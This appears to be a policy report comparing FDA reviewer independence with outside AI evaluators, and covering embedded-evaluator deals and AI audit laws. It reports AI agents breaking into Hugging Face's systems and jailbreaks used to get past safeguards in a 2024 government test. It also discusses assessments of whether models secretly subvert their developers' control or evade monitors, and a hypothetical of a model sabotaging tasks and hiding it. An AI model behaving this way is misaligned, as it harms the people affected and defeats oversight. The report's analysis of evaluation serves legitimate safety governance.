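The FDA's reviewers work for the government, unlike Europe's private certifiers. The agency is part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose secretary answers to the President. Several events in 2025 and 2026 tested how much protection reviewers have from the people above them.

In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly a fifth of the agency's workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). HHS said that it was centralizing administrative work and that the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors. But by January 2026 the drug center had lost nearly 20% of its staff to layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report*.

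The agency's accounts suggest a smaller loss. The FDA reported that staff time spent on drug reviews rose slightly in the year to September 2025, from 5,001 to 5,153 full-time posts. In the drug center, it fell by only about 1%. But these figures cover a year that began before the cuts, count approved leave as time worked, and include support staff. The loss of reviewing capacity was probably between 1% and 20%. A shortage of fees does not explain the loss, because the agency finished the year with $414 million in unspent drug fees, up from $297 million.

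The leadership changed even faster. In April and May 2026 the FDA lost Commissioner Marty Makary, his principal deputy, and the heads of the centers for drugs and for vaccines and other biological products. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run the food division, became acting commissioner, according to Mondaq's *Will The CNPV Program See Its First Birthday?* (2026). By December the administration had named Sara Brenner, Makary's former deputy, acting commissioner. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts now expect the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

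HHS responded that Makary's reforms would continue. An elected government is entitled to choose the agency's leaders, and a change of leaders does not prove that anyone distorted a review. But acting officials have little job security, so it is harder for them to defend an unwelcome finding. Reviewers may hesitate to take a stand if they don't know who will be in charge next month.

### Priority vouchers and overruled reviewers

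Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program in June 2025. It aimed to review drugs that served "national priorities" within one to two months. Career scientists normally lead FDA reviews and spend months on the data. Under the voucher program, a council of senior officials also discussed each drug and voted on its approval.

The program soon became part of the President's effort to lower drug prices. The Independent reported that when the White House announced price cuts, it repeatedly announced FDA vouchers for the same companies. Cheaper drugs are good for patients, but a company's agreement to lower its prices is not evidence that its new drug is safe. Unnamed sources said that George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug center, had declined to sign approvals under the program. Brenner was due to take over the task but declined as well after looking into the legal issues.

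Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the FDA's drug center in late 2025, said the firewall between political appointees and review decisions had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*). An HHS spokesman replied that the voucher program prioritized "gold standard scientific review" and aimed to deliver effective treatments.

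The department's argument was reasonable, because voucher holders could submit their data in stages and talk to reviewers more often, which can save time without lowering the standard of evidence. A voucher also didn't guarantee approval. The FDA refused one voucher drug, bitopertin, and had approved seven by June 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*. But large drug companies that stood to benefit, including Merck and Johnson & Johnson, asked the agency to be clearer about how it chose and reviewed the drugs.

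By November the FDA had quietly shelved its priority voucher program, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). HHS maintained that the program was continuing, but the FDA had awarded no vouchers since Makary left, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

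Outside the voucher program, senior officials also overruled reviewers. Memos the FDA published in July 2025 show that Vinay Prasad, then head of the center responsible for vaccines, rejected his staff's recommendation to approve two COVID-19 vaccines for everyone aged 12 and over. He limited them to people aged 65 and over and to younger people with a health condition that put them at higher risk. He argued that COVID-19 had become less dangerous, so even rare side effects might outweigh the benefit for healthy younger people.

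This is a scientific argument that other experts can examine, whatever they think of Prasad's politics. His predecessor, Peter Marks, overruled reviewers in the opposite direction to approve a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. When reviewers and managers disagree, someone has to decide, and the reviewers are not always right. The important safeguard is that the official's written reasons address the product's benefits and risks and are published alongside the staff's view.

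The case of Tzield, Sanofi's diabetes drug, is harder to defend. Sanofi reportedly asked the FDA to revoke the drug's voucher after Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug center, interfered in the review. Her successor, Michael Davis, confirmed the interference in a June 2026 memo, according to BioSpace. The agency deserves credit because the confirmation came from one of its own officials, but he wrote the memo after she had left.

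### The six questions, answered for drugs and devices

| Question | FDA reviewer | European device certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | FDA managers, under leaders chosen by the administration | Manufacturer, from a list of approved certifiers |
| Who pays? | FDA, mostly from pooled company fees | Manufacturer |
| Who can dismiss? | The government | Manufacturer, by changing certifier; a national authority can also withdraw approval |
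| Who controls access? | The company holds the data, but the FDA can demand more and refuse approval without it | Manufacturer, subject to required audits and surprise visits |
| Who controls publication? | FDA, within disclosure and secrecy laws | Mostly the certifier and manufacturer |
| To whom does the evaluator answer? | FDA leaders, and through them the health secretary and the President | National authority, and the manufacturer as a client |

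FDA reviewers are neutral toward any one drug company, even though company fees supply most of the money. Nothing in the table gives them similar protection from the government. If Congress replaced the fees with tax money, the industry would lose some of its influence over deadlines, but the reviews would depend even more on politicians.

Publication offers some protection against both. The FDA posts its staff's assessments of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can often see when a senior official has overruled them. Refusals are less visible. The agency began publishing batches of complete response letters, which explain its refusals, only in 2025 and, according to Liu, appeared to have paused by November 2026. An official who blocked a good drug for political reasons would therefore be harder to catch than one who approved a bad one.

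## AI pre-release testing: evaluators who work by the developer's permission

An AI developer can usually release a model even if it turns away outside testers, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug if it withholds data from the FDA. Testers therefore have to ask developers for access and accept most of the conditions attached. Those conditions improved in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside the companies, though neither company announced that these evaluators could stop a release.

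### How an outside test runs

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what the evaluator will investigate, see and publish. Reuters saw one such contract, under which the evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, but it is a bigger problem for an evaluator because almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, including its faults.

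The developer then supplies a version of the model. Training produces a series of saved copies, called checkpoints, and developers often keep changing the model after outside testing starts. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4, for example, concerned an early copy. A late copy is closer to what the public will use but leaves less time to fix problems, so testing several copies helps. Under a newer agreement, Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That might reveal when in training an unwanted behavior appeared.

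The time allowed for testing varies widely. SecureBio had four working days to test OpenAI's Astra model, while Apollo is to spend four months inside OpenAI. Even a well-informed evaluator can misjudge how long the work will take. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters reports that they spent six days there over three visits, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. This was an incident investigation, but a pre-release evaluator with a fixed deadline could easily have had to stop after the second day.

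The evaluator also needs to know whether the model's safeguards are on. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 dangerous questions and it refuses 95 of them. This shows that the safeguards usually work, but not how many questions the model could answer without them. With the safeguards off, it might answer 80 correctly, and anyone who stole the model or found a way around its refusals could get those answers. Testing only with the safeguards off would exaggerate the danger from an ordinary user, so a good evaluation needs both tests. As long as the developer keeps the model on its own computers, only the developer can arrange the test with the safeguards off.

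Government testers have long examined both abilities and safeguards. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the first joint pre-release test by the US and UK institutes, in 2024, of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, to obtain answers the model should have refused to give. The scores are far out of date, but they show why a single verdict on "safety" would have been unhelpful. The model's safeguards were weak, which would have been much more worrying if it had been better than mediocre at hacking.

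The developer normally reads a draft before publication. It can correct mistakes and remove secrets, but it can also try to soften the report. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

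This is unusually direct evidence of how dependence on access can affect a report. METR takes no money from AI companies, and the worry was about outside investigation in general as well as METR's own future access. The evaluators may well have been right to take it into account, but readers cannot easily tell which sentences would have been harsher if the evaluators had a legal right to return.

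### Who pays the evaluators

Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the 2024 test. The US institute began testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements that covered tests before and after release. Developers have some reason to invite government testers even when they have no duty to, because governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators don't. Anthropic's spokesperson told FedScoop that outside testing was especially useful for understanding a model's effects on national security.

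Among the research groups, METR has the clearest rule against taking the companies' money, though it accepts free access to their models. Anthropic contracted Apollo to test Claude Opus 4, and SecureBio has worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the terms of these contracts are rarely public, readers usually can't tell whether a test by Apollo or SecureBio was paid work, or how much of the group's income came from the developer.

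Commercial evaluators normally expect payment. They include Irregular, a security company that tests how well AI models can hack, and Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is to evaluate Anthropic's models, try to break their safeguards and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

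This payment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic could reply that Accenture is far too large to depend on one client's evaluation fees. Anthropic also wants public money or a pooled fund to take over the funding eventually, and Accenture is free to evaluate other developers' models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

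Accenture's other business with Anthropic is the more serious objection. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group built around Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on the model, according to Anthropic (2025). Faculty's evaluators might find that Claude sometimes sabotages long office tasks and conceals it, while their colleagues at Accenture are selling Claude to businesses for exactly those tasks. Accenture's size makes it less dependent on the evaluation fee but worsens this conflict, because sales of Claude-based services could be worth much more than the fee.

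Accenture also has a reason to be careful, since its clients would be angry if it vouched for a model that then damaged their business. Anthropic argued that Accenture's experience of how companies use AI would inform its evaluations, and that seems right. These are good reasons to have Accenture as one of several evaluators, but not to rely on its word alone.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the advance of AI models. As a first step, he committed his company to taking in embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would do so too. The Hugging Face attack had recently alarmed the field, and both companies had reason to show that outsiders were watching them.

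Embedding is meant to let evaluators examine the company as well as the model. An outsider who receives a finished model can measure what it does, but can't see what happened during training, what warnings the staff raised or why managers decided to go ahead. According to Anthropic, embedded evaluators can follow these decisions, talk directly to employees, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

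The pledges also covered publication. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. In a public letter that month, evaluators asked for, at a minimum, control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

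### The argument over what evaluators may publish

In mid-October Reuters reported that the two companies had privately been asking for much more control. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

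Both companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to their competitors. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but either measure could damage the evaluation. Employees are less likely to speak frankly to evaluators while a colleague is watching. A ban on working for two developers would shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make it harder for anyone to compare the companies. METR has since agreed to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the ban does not seem to apply to whole organizations, although individual staff may still face one.

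Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it said it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacted confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

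Anthropic's answer confirms part of the anonymous account, because requiring its approval for a new evaluator's report gives it editorial control over that report. The account may still have overstated the companies' demands, or the demands may have changed before the companies replied. A new evaluator might well be careless with secrets, but Anthropic could redact them. The right to approve the whole report would also let it block an embarrassing conclusion that contains no secrets.

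Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies can use their control over access as leverage over what evaluators report, and that evaluators know this even if nobody says so. Contract terms can reduce this leverage but can't remove it while the developer chooses whom to invite back.

### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. It withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share design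 details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was removed. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions.

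METR's position is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. The top tier adds the employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it may give SecureBio wider rights after the current review.

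It makes sense to give a new partner limited access until it has shown it can keep secrets, but it is awkward that the same company decides when an evaluator has earned promotion. If two evaluators in the lowest tier do equally careful work but one is much more critical, outsiders can't check whether criticism affected which one Anthropic promoted. Publishing the criteria for promotion would help, as would letting someone outside the company apply them.

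Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, do not regard METR as independent of Anthropic. They point to the company's links with the AI safety movement, from which METR emerged. The links are real, but it is not obvious which way they would bias a finding. People who expect AI to be dangerous may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, or they may be too trusting of a company that shares their fears. The best answer would be to let evaluators with different views examine the same evidence, but so far METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

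The secrecy rules make it harder for others to check the work. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets and separates the team from colleagues with closer ties to the company, but it also prevents most of METR's own experts from examining the raw evidence behind the team's conclusions.

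### What METR could say in November

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

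METR's readers therefore learned its conclusions but could not check most of the reasoning. This matters all the more because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redactions. Its staff could have found a way to make AI research much faster, and publishing the details could speed up a race that many people want to slow down. But conflict between openness and secrecy is almost unavoidable in an assessment like this, because evidence of how AI speeds up research at one company would also help its rivals. METR added a table listing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which is probably the best compromise. Without the right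 to disclose redactions, METR would have had to publish a shorter report that looked complete.

It is also unclear how narrow Anthropic's power to redact is. In October the company described it as limited to a few categories fixed in advance. For the November assessment, METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. The assessment may have had its own terms, but readers still have reason to check the terms of each report, since the general description of a program may be more generous to evaluators.

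### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of what it calls embedded assessments. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, records from monitoring systems and OpenAI's researchers.

The four firms have different jobs. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will first look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and has also reached a preliminary agreement to test the monitors themselves. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests,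 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests its founders value their independence. Even so, a company that helps a developer train its models is partly judging its own work if it later says the training went well.

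Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, so its agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about models working against their developers |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses the staff; Apollo can suggest others |
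| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, model design | Agreed models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list questions it could not answer.

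Apollo cannot publish information based on its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for two days during training. Apollo can report this if the logs show it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm it, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

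The rule has a fair purpose, since an employee can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and publication would make the claim look like established fact. But an outsider often cannot produce records to prove a true claim. Since a company can usually refute a false one from its own records, the rule would be fairer if Apollo could publish an employee's account as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's answer.

### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

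Many safety researchers thought the program fell well short of what Altman had promised in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages.

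OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to other employees and could use a process to obtain OpenAI's statement on things they had learned informally. OpenAI also said the program supported its commitments under the White House accord it had signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. He welcomed the program and its choice of partners but concluded that it did not fulfill that pledge.

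That is probably the right reading. "Employee-like access" has no official definition, but few employees are limited to a list of colleagues with whom they can speak freely. In OpenAI's defence, a narrow agreement can still provide excellent evidence. UA.News reports that Apollo will receive training results with the rewards and available reasoning traces, which are records of the steps a model wrote out before acting. An employee might not know to ask for these, so Apollo may learn more about the four agreed claims than most employees know.

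This arrangement is weak on everything outside those claims. OpenAI says it wants assessors to uncover failures it may not have anticipated, but an agreement can't specify those failures in advance. Chance remarks and worried employees are among the more likely ways to discover them, and OpenAI has restricted both. An assessor who could read internal messages would also notice when a warning circulated widely among staff but never reached a formal safety report.

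Employees may be cautious even with approved contacts, because two former OpenAI employees linked disputed dismissals there to their communication with outside evaluators. Even if OpenAI is right that the two broke its rules on sensitive information, it needs to tell its staff exactly what they may say to an evaluator, because an employee who is unsure will probably say nothing. A written promise not to retaliate for good-faith answers, with someone outside the company to hear complaints, would do OpenAI little harm if it has nothing to hide.

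### Government testers also need permission

A government institute still depends on the developer for access to the model, even though no developer pays it or can dismiss its staff. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

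The White House can also affect UK AISI's access to new models. In September 2026 it asked for them to be withheld from the institute until the United States had reviewed them, and it reversed the request in October. The institute's expertise, funding and legal status did not change during this period, but its access depended on foreign companies and, for a time, on a foreign government with its own reasons for wanting to review the models first.

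One argument for letting one government go first is that if a model reveals a new way to attack computer systems, fewer people will learn about it when fewer institutes test the model. But the two institutes can catch each other's mistakes, and a second review is most useful when the first comes from a government that also wants its country's companies to win. Outsiders had a harder time judging the US review because the administration had not published the framework for it.

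UK AISI therefore has some of the same incentives as an unpaid university lab. Its staff won't lose their jobs over a critical report, but if developers stopped letting it test new models, it would soon have little to publish. This gives it a reason to be tactful, though it doesn't show that UK AISI has softened any finding. CAISI is in a somewhat stronger position, because the largest American developers have many reasons to stay on good terms with their own government.

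Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. Government acted as a gatekeeper for that model only if Anthropic legally needed an official's permission to restore it. If Anthropic could have restored it whenever it liked, the decision was still Anthropic's, even if officials had asked for the suspension. The episode should not count as government clearance without evidence of a binding order and an official decision to lift it.

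Even a binding suspension would have been narrower than drug approval. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, while a model subject only to suspension stays available unless officials notice a problem and act in time. Developers would also have learned little about what they had to prove about the next model unless the government published its reasons for the suspension.

### Who controls each kind of AI evaluator

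The arrangements differ within each group, and many terms are private, so these answers describe the usual position at the end of 2026.

| Question | Government institutes | Research groups | Commercial evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Government creates the institute, but the developer agrees to each test | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | METR refuses payment from AI companies; terms for others are often private | Usually the developer, as with Accenture |
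| Who can dismiss? | Government, though the developer can stop supplying models | Developer, by ending access | Developer, by ending the contract |
| Who controls access? | Developer, sometimes under pressure from a government | Developer | Developer |
| Who controls publication? | Institute and government, within the agreement | METR at Anthropic, subject to redactions; SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval | New evaluators at Anthropic need its approval |
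| To whom does the evaluator answer? | Ministers or officials | Its own board and funders | Its owners, and the developer as a client |

By these answers, the government institutes are neutral evaluators, while the research groups and companies are commissioned ones, even when they are unpaid. METR has more freedom at Anthropic than that label suggests. It funds its own work, sees nearly as much information as the company's risk staff and can publish a damaging conclusion. An institute that is formally neutral but gets only a few days with a model may produce a less informative report.

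None of these evaluators can block a release under the arrangements described here. They can warn the developer, and most can warn the public in some form. A warning may be enough when the developer fears embarrassment or wants to fix the problem. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change its practices.

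A developer could give an evaluator similar power by contract, without waiting for a law. The contract would bar the developer from releasing a model until an evaluator such as METR confirmed that it had examined the final version and found no unresolved serious risk. This would still be weaker than the FDA's authority because the developer could later end the contract, though it would have to do so openly. NFL clubs accept a similar limit when an outside neurologist has to approve a player's return.

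## Proposals and laws that would make AI evaluators answer to an independent body

A developer can end a contract that lets an evaluator block its releases, but it could not cancel a law that did the same. In 2026 several US states passed laws about outside AI evaluators, and members of Congress introduced a bill that goes further than any of them. Most of these measures specify who may act as an evaluator or how often a company must hire one, and none requires an evaluator's consent before a release.

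Many of the American proposals rely on *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates. The authority can withdraw the license or designation if an IVO breaks its conditions, so an IVO answers to someone besides its client. How much this helps depends on who assigns the IVO, who pays it, who receives its findings and whether anyone has to act on them.

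### California designates evaluators but requires no evaluations

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how evaluators apply to become IVOs, what they must prove and how they can lose the status. The agency must consider whether an evaluator has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. An evaluator paid by that company could still be an IVO, provided that the payment is at reasonable market rates and does not depend on the result.

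California's SB 813 does not require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), but it gives them an incentive to do so. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. Connecticut offers a similar advantage to companies that join a pilot with up to five IVOs, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Both schemes are voluntary, so a developer that wants to hide problems with its model can decline to be evaluated.

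The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a more ambitious January version of the bill, which would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The analysis lists Fathom, which promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. The final law gives the work to the existing agency and requires IVOs to report to it every year on their methods and funding, but not on individual models.

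The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, MLex (2026) reported. Auditors must register by 2029. Supervising them may be expensive. An earlier version would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors, and the agency expected it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). For comparison, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts CAISI's entire budget at $15 million.

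Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". A registry of auditors makes audits easier to require later, because lawmakers can point to auditors who already meet some standard. Until audits are required, the registry mostly helps companies that want an audit anyway.

### Compulsory checks in Illinois and Europe

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large AI developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028, whereas California will not require anyone to hire its approved evaluators. The Illinois auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but the law names no authority to decide who qualifies, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

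Auditing a company once a year is also very different from clearing a model for release. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers average about two months between releases, so a developer could release six models between audits. The audit might show that the company handles risk carefully, but a customer could not learn from it whether the company's latest model is safe.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a rule about models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on the market, at least where they can find qualified assessors. The code also has criteria for treating one model as "similarly safe" to another. This is sensible because developers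 update their models constantly, and fully reviewing every small change would use up the available evaluators.

The exception for a shortage of assessors is reasonable while the field is so small, but it also gives developers a reason not to search very hard. A regulator could limit this problem by asking which evaluators the developer approached, how much time it offered them and why they declined. Another gap is that Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

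Outside evaluators cannot veto a release in Europe either. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the company does not need the Commission's approval to release one.

### The FRONTIER Act: a licence, a report and a power to suspend

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require evaluators to be licensed and make assessments compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed it in July, and Congress had not passed it by October.

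The bill has two levels of outside checking. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an IVO, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. This second check matters because a company can do very well in the audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

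The IVO would report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would address any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish it, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security. Officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad, which evaluators working under a private contract cannot do.

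If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. The Secretary could then suspend the model, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on new findings. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

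Even so, the developer could release a model before any IVO had examined it. Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. The bill does require large developers to register in order to operate a frontier model, by filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee.

Precautions are acceptable under the FRONTIER Act if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms. But an FDA reviewer has trial data on both, while an IVO would have to weigh the future usefulness of a general-purpose model against disasters that have not happened. A developer can also always predict enormous benefits. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, which makes the choice of IVO more important.

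The developer chooses the IVO and pays it. The bill sets no minimum term for the engagement, so a developer might replace a strict IVO with a more agreeable one. The main protection is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended fixes that the developer ignored. This gives IVOs a good reason to be strict, but it may also tempt them to recommend so many fixes that they would keep their licence whatever went wrong.

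A careless IVO would face almost no penalty beyond losing its licence, because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for many years. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order a second assessment to see whether it reproduces the first one's findings, and doing this regularly would help. The repeat readings in Gujarat checked pollution auditors in the same way.

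The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in this area, including outside audits. Illinois's audit requirement looks vulnerable, though a court might decide that a law already in force is not "new". California's two laws are probably safer because they mostly regulate the evaluators.

### Voluntary rules: AEF-1 and the White House accord

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. METR, Transluce, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and four other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on standards, according to Brundage and colleagues. The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions on access, conflicts of interest and disclosure, including the employment check that Bak-Coleman criticised. If an evaluation falls short of the other conditions, disclosure lets readers allow for the shortfall.

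SecureBio helped found the Forum, yet it tested OpenAI's Astra model in four working days, when AEF-1 says 20 are often necessary. SecureBio could have refused, but then it would not have tested the model. Under a voluntary standard, evaluators face this choice whenever a developer offers less than the standard recommends. The standard would have more authority if a public body adopted it. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, since the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments after considering existing best practices.

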